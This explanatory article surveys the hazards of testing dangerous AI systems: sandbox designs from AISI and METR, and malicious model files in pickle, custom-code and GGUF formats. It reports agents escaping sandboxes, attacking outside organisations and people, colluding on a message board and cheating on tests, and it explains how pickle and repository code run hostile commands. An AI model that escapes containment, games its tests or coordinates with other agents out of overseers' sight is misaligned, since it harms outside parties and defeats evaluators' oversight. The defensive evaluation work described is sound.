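# Hazards of testing and inspecting dangerous AI systems

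## What is tested, and whom a test can harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something harmful, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people or helping someone to build a weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release. Outside bodies also run them, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the non-profit METR and the security company Irregular. An evaluator is any person or organisation that runs these tests, inside or outside the company that built the model. Testing is itself hazardous because a model with a harmful ability may use that ability during the test. In 2026, models acted against real outside systems or people during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

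*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of how to test AI models for danger. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, persuasion, long-range planning and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. It also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and calls tests of the latter alignment evaluations. A capability test usually asks the model directly to do something harmful, in a setting where doing it should hurt nobody.

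### A simple test

Tests of hacking ability often take the form of a capture-the-flag task, an exercise from human hacking competitions in which the aim is to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. In a simple version, the evaluator sets up two simulated machines on a private network. One runs a small website with a deliberate flaw and stores a line of random text in a file. The other gives the model a command line. The evaluator asks the model to break into the website's machine and report the text, and a program compares the answer with the real flag. The test is easy to run many times because nobody has to judge the quality of the attack. However, since the program checks only the answer, a correct flag does not show how the model got it. In the tests reported in OpenAI's *o1 system card*, most of the solutions that two models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen.

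A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to attempt the task. The model writes a request to run a command, a program runs the command and returns the output as text, and the model writes its next request. An agent is a model connected to tools in this way that works through many steps by itself. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. OpenAI allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use in a run and 12 runs at each task. A transcript is the stored record of a run, with the model's reasoning, its actions and the results of its tools. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a single search of transcripts that covered 141,006 runs.

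The commands run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate whatever runs in it from other systems. Some sandboxes are containers, which share the core of the host computer's operating system. Others are virtual machines, simulated computers that have their own operating systems and are more strongly separated from the host. The model itself usually runs elsewhere. In Inspect, the open-source testing software described in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a controlling program outside the sandbox sends in the commands that the model requests. The sandbox therefore confines the effects of those commands, and an agent that breaks out can affect more systems without necessarily having copied itself anywhere.

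### Weights, answers and actions

How much a model can harm an evaluator depends on the form in which the evaluator handles it. A stored model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced, and the weights do nothing until a program loads them. But Pickle, a Python format common for model weights, can run code when a program loads the file, so a file from an untrustworthy source can attack the machine that opens it. This attack is ordinary malicious software and doesn't depend on the model's abilities. Weights are also worth stealing, since a thief gets the model without the filters that surround the released product.

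A loaded model without tools can only answer. It cannot open a network connection or read a file that nobody has given it, so it can affect the world only through people who read its answers. It can still deceive, persuade or give bad advice, and an evaluator who runs its code on a work laptop gives it a way to act directly. Shevlane and colleagues mention a Google DeepMind test in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. They also mention that the Alignment Research Center, while testing OpenAI's GPT-4, had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

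Without a helper, an agent can run programs, read any file and use any password within its reach, and send data wherever the network allows. The evaluator decides what the agent can reach, and can easily misjudge it. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains that an agent's tools stay outside the sandbox, and only the work they send to it runs inside. A web-search tool, for instance, still works when the container's network connection is cut, because it runs outside the container. The documentation also warns that a capable model may gain full control of its container, so a restricted user account there is poor protection.

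### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Developers release their models with cyber classifiers, filters that block harmful hacking requests or outputs. Evaluators often switch these filters off because a low score with them running could mean either that the model cannot hack or that a filter stopped it. The developer needs to know which before deciding how strong the filter must be. OpenAI says in its technical report on the escape of its models in July 2026 that it tests without classifiers to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) gave the same reason after incidents at two outside testers, and added that such tests do not measure how its models ordinarily behave in public use. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), running without these safeguards is standard in cybersecurity evaluations.

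Models tested with their classifiers switched off usually keep some restraint. The models in Anthropic's incidents had kept their safety training, although the company sometimes tests versions without it. But Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did under test, and that testing without those safeguards is safe only with proper containment.

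Evaluators also test unreleased models, because the results help to decide whether and how to release them. Some of these models will never be sold, such as the research prototype behind most of OpenAI's July incident. Nobody has long experience of how an unreleased model behaves, and evaluators must choose the containment before they know what the model can do. AISI wrote in 2025 that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how proficient it will be and whether it will pursue goals of its own.

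Earlier tests can miss some of a model's abilities. Shevlane and colleagues recommended studying smaller or older models for early warnings, but conceded that some abilities appear only at greater scale. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. METR had at most two weeks with any version of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, and could not confidently say how capable they might prove. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have five days.

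A containment decision can also become outdated. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had accepted the risk of giving agents internet access when models were weaker, and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved.

### Whom a test can harm

Shevlane and colleagues foresaw that harm could occur during evaluation. In their extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself ends with the model spreading. The harms recorded so far are smaller, and they begin with the evaluator's own machines and secrets. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI gained administrator control of a research computer cluster and obtained authentication tokens associated with the service that stores the company's secrets. Two weeks earlier, heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal software server. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

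A test can harm outside people and organisations that never agreed to it. Some become targets by mistake, like the real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional company in an Anthropic exercise. Others are in a position to block the agent's goal, like the maintainer of an open-source project whom an agent pressed to approve malicious code during a test at AISI.

There is less evidence about harm to the evaluator's staff. Shevlane and colleagues list corrupting an engineer as one way a model might break out, which would make anyone with the right passwords a target. They also warn that tests could cause emotional distress to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Employees who read transcripts of manipulation or violence all day may well face something similar, though this is an inference from that warning.

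The test result can also be wrong. If an agent finds the answer somewhere instead of solving the task, the evaluator will credit it with a skill it has not shown. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. AISI found that every model it tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, Axios reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI defined cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action an agent took to reach the task's goal, so the figures cover more than stolen answers.

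A test run can do damage that lasts after it ends. During the July incident, an agent at OpenAI copied a private set of test materials, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public site. At AISI, an agent left instructions and accounts online that agents in other runs found and used, so those runs no longer measured what each agent could do alone. If test questions leak into the training data for later models, a good score may reflect memorization. An evaluator who trusts a spoiled result can clear a dangerous model for release.

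### Three ways out of a test

An out-of-scope action is any action beyond those authorised for the test, regardless of the route that made it possible. Agents reached the outside world by three routes in 2026.

| Route | How the agent reaches the outside | Incident in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape | It exploits a flaw in the isolation | OpenAI: models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
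| Open path | It uses a connection that the evaluator wrongly believed was closed | Anthropic: Claude models attacked real organisations from test environments that Irregular ran |
| Misuse of granted access | It turns internet access that the evaluator allowed for one purpose to another | AISI: agents in a cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, targeted real people |

Of these, only the escape took unusual skill. OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic's models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and AISI stressed that no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox. A model too weak to escape a sandbox can therefore still do damage if the evaluator has misjudged the network. The routes can also combine. Before the escape, agents at OpenAI had left one another messages on an internal server without exploiting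 any flaw, using credentials the company had given them for downloading software.

Even when the route is known, it can be unclear how much of the fault lies with the model. Anthropic at first described its open-path incidents as closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access and they appeared to mistake real targets for simulated ones. In September, after more analysis, it attributed the attacks partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify carrying on. It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the attacks.

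### The o1 episode of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI described a small forerunner of these incidents. It was an odd run by o1-preview, one of the company's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The tested version lacked the additional safety training of the release candidates. It was told to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a container, but a bug in the test infrastructure had kept the container from starting, so the task was impossible as designed.

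The model could not connect to its target, so it scanned the local network for it. A misconfiguration had left the control interface for the host machine's containers reachable, and the model found it. Through that interface it identified the broken container and briefly tried to work out why it would not start. When this failed, it started a new copy of the container and changed the start command so that the flag appeared in the log, where the model read it.

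OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary systems administration, and said that its infrastructure had remained secure and did not rely on the container barrier for security. It also saw elements of power seeking in the run, because the model reached a goal that should have been impossible by acquiring more resources and using them in an unexpected way. These readings are compatible, since the model stayed inside OpenAI's test infrastructure but gained control over part of the host that nobody had meant to give it. The flag it returned was no evidence of the skill the task was supposed to measure.

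The stakes were also low. The safety-trained o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school-level tasks and 2.5% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. METR and the research group Redwood Research found that by July 2026 around 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes were collaborating on a message board to cheat on their test, and that around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

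## Judging how much containment a test needs

Before running a test, an evaluator has to decide how strongly to contain it, based on what the model may be able to do, which tools it will get, what it could reach with them, and how bad the worst result would be. The evaluator chooses the tools and controls much of what the model can reach, but can only guess at the model's ability. It is safer to assume that the model is more capable than the last one tested, and to choose containment strong enough for the worst plausible result.

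An agent's reach is easy to underestimate. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name from inside the sandbox, inferred who a human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such details would help an agent that set out to deceive or pressure staff.

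In writing about its products, Anthropic uses the term "blast radius" for the damage an autonomous agent could do, and lists controlling the agent's environment as one way to limit it. In April 2026, the company judged that the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview was too high for release. A developer can withhold such a model, but an evaluator who has to test it can only change its environment, for example by removing passwords and connections that the task doesn't need.

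### AISI's protocol

AISI published a sandboxing protocol with its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** covers which tools the model gets and whether it can execute code.
- **Host** covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping to, or damaging, the machine underneath.
- **Network** covers which outside systems the model can contact, including the internet.

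The axes are separate because strong containment on one does not make up for weak containment on another. A model that can only search the web runs no code, so it needs little protection on the host axis, but it may have wide network access. In the 2026 incidents at Anthropic and AISI, the agents got out through network connections, so a stronger barrier around the host would not have stopped them.

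AISI expects a senior responsible owner and the technical leads to use their own judgement alongside the protocol in each case, choosing a more secure sandbox for a more capable model or a higher-stakes test. It also supplies three plugins for building the sandbox. AISI recommends starting with the simplest, which uses Docker Compose, a tool for running several containers together. The second uses Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster of machines, and is meant for more complex environments and for tests that need containers to start and stop with demand. The third is for high-risk evaluations and uses Proxmox, which runs virtual machines.

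Moving a dangerous test from Docker on one machine to a Kubernetes cluster adds scale, but it may add little protection for the host machine. METR's tests run on a Kubernetes cluster, and in its ordinary configuration an agent's commands still reach the kernel (the core of the operating system) of a machine that other sandboxes share.

The choice of plugin does not determine whether a test has network access. The Docker configuration that Inspect generates disables network access. A custom configuration supplied by the evaluator replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker Compose allows outbound internet access by default. AISI tells users to restore the restriction unless the test needs a network.

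### METR's two levels

METR built its testing platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect but uses a coarser scale. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes its two levels, standard and strict. At the standard level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's author decides what it may contact. At the strict level, containers run without special privileges, the evaluator's list of permitted sites overrides the task's network settings, and a hardened layer keeps the agent's commands away from the shared kernel. METR advises using the strict level for every test that can run under it.

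At both levels, a sandbox starts with no internet access and cannot reach other tests. Hawk also rejects Inspect's "local" option, which has no sandbox, because it would give the agent's commands access to the controlling program's files and credentials.

If Hawk cannot apply one of the strict controls, it does not start the test. This guards against a common failure of graded schemes, in which a test runs at a different level from the one recorded. The exception is for graphics processors, which AI research tasks often need. None of METR's hardened layers can pass one through to the sandbox, so if an evaluator allows the exception, the test runs in an ordinary container despite its strict label. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating by cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval of actions or using dedicated machines.

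### Three tests compared

The table applies AISI's three axes and METR's two levels to three tests of increasing danger.

| Test | Tooling | Host | Network | METR's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer test | No tools | No sandbox needed | None | Standard |
| Coding agent | Command line and file editor | Hardened container or small virtual machine | Named software sites only | Strict |
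| Hacking agent | Command line and hacking tools | Its own virtual machine | Simulated targets only | Strict, on a virtual machine |

In one introductory example in AISI's *Inspect* documentation, a model answers short factual questions and a model grades the answers. The example has no sandbox because nothing executes what the model writes. METR also allows text-only tests to run without a sandbox at its standard level, but refuses to run them if the evaluator asks for the strict level, because there is no sandbox for the controls to apply to.

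Small changes to a test can make its containment grade wrong. If the questions ask for code and the scoring program runs the answers to check them, the test now executes untrusted code and needs a sandbox. Turning on the model provider's web search also changes the grade, and METR tells evaluators to treat it as granting network access.

Suppose a coding agent's task is to repair a faulty program. The agent edits files, runs the program and downloads software libraries, so it executes code that nobody has read. In an ordinary container, only the shared kernel would separate that code from other people's tests. At METR's strict level, the evaluator would list the library sites by exact name, and the agent could contact only those. The worst result is probably damage to a shared machine or misuse of the download route. OpenAI's agents misused their download route to leave one another messages,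 so it is worth checking what an agent could write to even a short list of permitted sites.

An evaluator testing a model's hacking ability asks it to break into things, often with its cyber classifiers off, and has to assume that it may turn the same skill on the sandbox. AISI's introductory capture-the-flag example uses a plain Docker container. That may be adequate for a weak model, but a strong one belongs in the high-risk class for which AISI supplies virtual machines. METR offers a virtual machine with its own kernel, and says that an agent in full control of that kernel would still be inside the machine. One of METR's network settings lets the agent reach only the other machines in the exercise and any outside sites the evaluator lists. For high-risk runs, METR also advises having a person review the agent's actions live, because isolation doesn't limit what an agent does in the places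 it can reach.

A weaker containment setting sometimes suits a test better than the strongest one. METR measured about 35 program starts a second in a simple loop on its most closed virtual-machine network, compared with about 410 on its open one. Programs built for older 32-bit processors don't run on the closed network at all. A hacking agent that had to attack such a program there would fail regardless of its skill, and a careless evaluator could record the failure as evidence of safety. METR offers a separate kind of virtual machine for 32-bit programs, which it says is weaker in one respect. Forgetting to include a site in the list of permitted sites can mislead an evaluator in the same way, because the mistake appears only as failed connections in the transcript. The evaluator has to read some failed runs to know whether the model or the containment caused the failure.

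### The comparison with biosafety

Biologists make a similar decision using a shared scale. The current US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (sixth edition, 2020), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, defines four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle agents such as Ebola virus in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The level depends on the planned work as well as the organism, so growing HIV in bulk calls for more containment than handling a patient's blood sample. In the same way, an AI model needs more containment with a command line than without one. At every level, procedures and training matter as well as physical barriers, and METR's advice to add live human review follows similar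 reasoning.

Unlike a pathogen, an agent can search for a way out. It can examine its surroundings, try one route after another and, as OpenClaw did, work out who is running the experiment, so a barrier that is good enough against accidents may fail against an agent. AI testing also has no containment scale as settled as biology's. AISI has three axes, METR has two levels, and *Guillotine* (2025), a proposed design for isolating malicious models, has six levels. At the fourth, every processor is off and the network and power cables are physically disconnected. An evaluator cannot yet use a single number to tell another organisation how well contained a test was, as a biologist can.

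### When a grade goes out of date

A grade applies to a particular model, set of tools and version of a sandbox. It can go out of date as models improve, as AISI learned when it left its agents' internet access in place for too long. AISI's view of the threat has also changed. In August 2025 its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and defences against models that attack their own sandboxes were still a subject of research. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out, because more advanced agents might find and exploit flaws in the isolation.

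An existing model can become more dangerous, so a new model is not the only reason to reassess containment. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) cites two results that show this. Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker with at most $36 of computing could improve a hacking agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag tasks by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI found that models got further through multi-step attacks when they used more computing power during a run. The gains grew with the logarithm of the computing used and showed no sign of levelling off. Their best run completed 22 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An evaluator who raises the token budget tenfold may therefore be testing a more capable attacker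 under the old grade. Further training, a larger token budget, a new tool or a newly permitted site should each trigger a new assessment.

A sandbox can also become less secure over time. Researchers keep finding flaws in isolation software, and a sandbox product may go on using an old version after the software's makers release a fix. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products and found that some adopted fixes immediately, while at least one lagged by more than 471 days. The makers of the underlying software had generally released the fixes on the day the flaws became public. Two evaluators who both record "virtual machine" could therefore have quite different protection. A published flaw in the isolation software is a reason to review the grade even if the test has not changed.

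METR has automated part of this review. When an update to the underlying software adds a setting that nobody at METR has examined, Hawk rejects any test that uses it until someone has examined it. No such check exists for gradual changes in what models can do, and unexpected events during earlier tests may be the best warning. The server outage at OpenAI showed that agents were using a shared service in a way nobody had planned for. That was reason enough to reassess what they could reach, though it would be an overstatement to say the outage predicted the escape two weeks later.

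Event-based triggers still depend on somebody noticing the event. An accepted risk can pass from one model to the next without anyone deciding to renew it, so a written acceptance should name the models it covers and an expiry date. Models are now released a few months apart or less, so an annual review would be too slow.

It also helps to make containment harder to loosen than to tighten. In *Guillotine*, five of seven administrators must agree before a model moves to a less restrictive level, but three are enough to move it to a stricter one. The software that controls the model can tighten the isolation by itself but can never relax it. METR has a milder version of this rule, under which a single task can have a higher level than the set of tests it belongs to, but not a lower one.

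Evaluators under pressure to finish before a launch have an incentive to leave an old grade unchanged. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors working within AI companies review the criteria developers use to decide which agents need a sandbox, and check whether staff follow them. Developers may resist because a sandbox's configuration would be useful to an attacker, and an assessor who can inspect it is one more person who could leak it.

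## Opening model files from an untrusted source

Testing a model that someone else has published requires downloading and loading its files. On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, a folder that holds the weights and whatever else the model needs. A malicious file in that folder can take over the machine that opens it before the model has answered any questions. Evaluators probably face more of this risk than most users, because their work gives them reasons to open models that a cautious company would avoid, such as modified models advertised as no longer refusing harmful requests.

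### What a model file holds

A model file consists mostly of weights, stored in arrays. To use them, a program also needs the model's architecture, meaning how the arrays fit together and what calculation each layer performs. It needs various settings too and, for a chat model, a template that arranges the conversation in the format used in training. Some formats store only the weights, and the rest is kept in other files. Others also store the architecture, and a format flexible enough to describe any architecture can often describe any program.

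*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorted 15 model file formats by the risk that they carry malicious code. Five of them, pickle and its close relatives, can run any Python code when loaded. Four formats from the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and Keras can carry code in certain custom parts, such as a layer defined as a Python function. The researchers knew of no way to inject code into the other six, which include safetensors and GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. Safetensors and GGUF have both since featured in attacks or in demonstrations of possible attacks.

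### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle saves an object in a program's memory, such as a list or a layer of a neural network, as a file that another program can load. The file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Some instructions create a number or a piece of text, and others fetch a function by name and call it with values from the file. Legitimate files need such calls, for example to have PyTorch, a library for building models, reassemble an array of weights. But pickle does not restrict which functions a file may call, so a malicious file can call one that runs commands on the computer with all the permissions of the person who loaded the file.

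The format was designed to work this way, so no update will remove the danger. Harmful instructions may finish running before a load fails, so an error message doesn't mean they were stopped. File names don't reliably show whether a file contains a pickle. For example, a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training, often comes in PyTorch's own format, which is an archive with a pickle file inside.

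Security researchers have warned about pickle for more than a decade. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, measured how common it still was. In March 2025, 16,661 Hugging Face repositories had at least 1,000 downloads a month, and about 45% of them contained a pickle model. About 21% of the repositories had only pickle models, and these had more than 400 million downloads a month. Over 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so an evaluator cannot treat the format as a sign of bad intent.

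Developers who move to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all originally released as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues also found modified versions of them that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. An evaluator who has chosen a repository for its safe format therefore still needs to check which file the software will load.

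### Code that a repository asks the user to trust

A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to publish the code that computes it, or nobody else can easily run the model. Libraries that load models, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, can therefore download Python files from a model's repository and run them with all the user's permissions. The user first has to turn on an option to trust the repository's code. This risk remains even if the weights are in a safe format instead of pickle.

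*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured the practice on five platforms, identifying custom code by tags and characteristic file names. It also compared the platforms' safeguards as of October 2025.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Automated malware scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | None documented |
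| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | None documented, but maintainers review contributions |

None of the five platforms offered a comprehensive sandbox for running such code. The researchers traced which of the repositories' 128,487 Python files could run during loading and found 67,009. An evaluator who wants to read the code before trusting it can save time by starting with the files that can run during loading.

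The researchers then searched the code for weaknesses with several automated tools. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there concerned one low-severity coding habit. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, most often for loading untrusted data unsafely. A search for known malware patterns found matches in 7.0%, but more than four-fifths of the matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. These figures show that much of the code is careless, but the study doesn't include a count of malicious repositories.

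Users do not always understand what the trust option allows. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions about it and found that many people thought it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing which version of a model to download.

The option has also failed to work as intended. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. A milder flaw affected Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), the library saved a repository's code to the user's disk before asking for consent. It still required consent to run the code, but a user who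 refused could be left with an attacker's file on the machine.

### Attacks around safe formats

A safetensors file holds weights and one block of text metadata, and loading it involves very few kinds of operations. Independent auditors have examined the format. But in January 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a library may do something dangerous with the metadata after reading it.

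Unit 42 found this weakness in three libraries: NeMo from NVIDIA, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Each passed settings from a model's metadata to Hydra, a tool that builds the program components named in the settings. The libraries' developers had apparently overlooked that the settings could name any function, so an attacker could make the library run code by changing the metadata. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files. NeMo had probably had the weakness since 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used its format.

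Unit 42 warned the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries now have fixes that restrict which functions the settings can name. As of December 2025, the team had found no malicious model that exploited the weakness. The wider problem is that so much software handles model files. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of those libraries used Hydra in some way. An evaluator who opens many unusual models will need many of these libraries, including some that few people have examined.

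Attackers have hidden malware in GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the model files contained a hidden program for remotely controlling Windows computers. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program.

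The model's answer was thus part of the attack, and someone still had to run the command. A person might notice that the command was out of place, but an agent with command-line access might run it before anyone read it. Düzgün also describes a campaign aimed at coding agents. The title gives a number of victims, but a download does not show that anyone ran the malware.

### Malicious models found so far

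The first large count came from Zhao and colleagues, who ran their detector for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. By July 2024 it had checked 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, or about 13 in every 100,000. Pickle or a related format was used in 76 of them, and custom Keras layers in the other 15. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine or stole information, while others were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm. Düzgün's lower count of five does not show that malicious models have become rarer, because the two searches used different methods and platforms remove many malicious models once someone reports them.

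Zhao and colleagues also checked 176,386 datasets. Their findings matter to evaluators, who often download test questions as datasets. About 3.7% came with a script that ran when a user loaded the data, and nine of those scripts were malicious. One stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser. At the time, Hugging Face planned to stop running such scripts by default.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious pickle models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Both were designed to give an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. ReversingLabs found them because its own scanner checks for pickle files that can start other programs or run commands. It reported them on 20 January to Hugging Face, which removed them in less than 24 hours and improved its scanner. ReversingLabs identified no victims and thought the models looked more like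 a test of the technique than a finished campaign.

The attack with the largest apparent audience did not require tampering with the weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The fake repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but added an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script appeared to load a model while it fetched a program that stole passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots from Windows machines. That step failed on Linux and macOS.

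HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found the script on 7 May 2026. The repository had reached first place on the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these figures almost certainly inflated, so they are a poor guide to how many people were exposed. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. HiddenLayer did not give a number of victims. It also linked the attack to six repositories from another account, one of which posed as an "uncensored" model of the kind an evaluator might want to test.

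HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and to change every password stored on it. On an evaluator's workstation, those could include passwords that protect unreleased models and private test questions.

### Restricted loading and scanners

PyTorch can load a pickle checkpoint in a restricted mode, called weights-only loading, which permits a short list of functions and blocks all others. Scanners instead look for functions known to be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners, weights-only loading, and their own restricted loader, PickleBall, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. PickleBall analyses the source code of the library a model belongs to and works out which functions a harmless file would need.

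| Tool | Approach | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 |

The restricted loaders blocked every attack but also rejected many harmless files. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted mode would not load. These failures lead people to switch the protection off. The developers of Flair, a library for analysing text, disabled it in their own loading function because their models need functions outside the permitted list. An evaluator who follows Flair's instructions loses the protection without choosing to. PyTorch lets users add functions to the list, but they must judge which ones are safe.

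The restricted mode has had flaws too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands despite the restriction. Version 2.6.0 fixed this and made restricted loading the default. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, that let a file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. Evaluators who relied on the restricted mode in 2024 were less safe than its name suggested, and it may still have flaws that nobody has reported. The PyTorch version therefore belongs in every intake record. PickleBall may have a similar gap, since its developers could not rule out an attack that combines permitted functions in harmful ways.

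These results may overstate how well scanners work. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from collections that earlier detection tools had found on Hugging Face, so the sample contains few attacks that no tool can recognise. A list of dangerous functions can never be complete, and attackers have evaded several scanners, including Hugging Face's. Scanners for model files can also miss code elsewhere in a repository. Siddiq and colleagues tried four such tools on the repositories they had collected, and none flagged any of the code that could run during loading.

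When malicious files are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 13 in 100,000 models are malicious, as in the 2024 count. At the error rates in the table, ModelScan would catch 11 or 12 of them and raise about 6,300 false alarms. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because Kellas and colleagues drew their harmless models from libraries that define their own model classes, and such models are more likely to look suspicious. Still, users who see many false warnings may stop reading them. Hugging Face's scanner warned about one harmless Flair model with more than a million downloads, and the researchers had to study both the model file and Flair's source code to confirm it was safe.

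### Conversion, hashes and signatures

An evaluator who needs a model that exists only as a pickle file can convert it by loading it once on a disposable machine, saving the weights as safetensors, moving only the new file elsewhere and deleting the machine. Later users of the weights then never have to load the pickle. Loading it for the conversion can still run hostile code, so the disposable machine must hold no passwords and have no network connection. Such code could also alter the converted file, so the evaluator has to check that file on a clean machine.

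The original file may be harmful even if nothing suspicious happens during conversion. The password stealer in the Privacy Filter case checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine or under analysis. Malware that detects such signs may do nothing, leaving the file dangerous to the next person who opens it on an ordinary computer.

Hashes and signatures help an evaluator check whether a file is the one the publisher intended, but they do not show that the file is safe. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular secret key approved the file.

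How much hashes and signatures help depends on how the attacker reached the user. Siddiq and colleagues describe three possibilities. First, an attacker may tamper with a file on its way to the user or with a copy already saved on the user's disk. A hash obtained from a separate, trustworthy place will reveal either kind of tampering. Second, an attacker may take over a respected developer's account and replace the model there. A hash published on the same account is then useless because the attacker can replace it too, but a signature still helps if the developer keeps the signing key elsewhere. Third, an attacker may publish a harmful copy of a good model under a new name. Its hash and signature will be valid, so the evaluator has to find out who the publisher is. Hugging Face's badges for verified organisations help with this, though they confirm only identity and involve no security audit.

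Repositories can also change after publication. In the main GGUF campaign, the attacker planted the hidden program first and altered the template later, so anyone who inspected only the early version would have missed the second part of the attack. Evaluators can guard against this by pinning a revision, which means always requesting the same exact version of the repository. However, pinning doesn't cover anything the files fetch from elsewhere. The script in the fake Privacy Filter repository fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could change what the script did without changing its hash.

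### Taking in an unknown checkpoint

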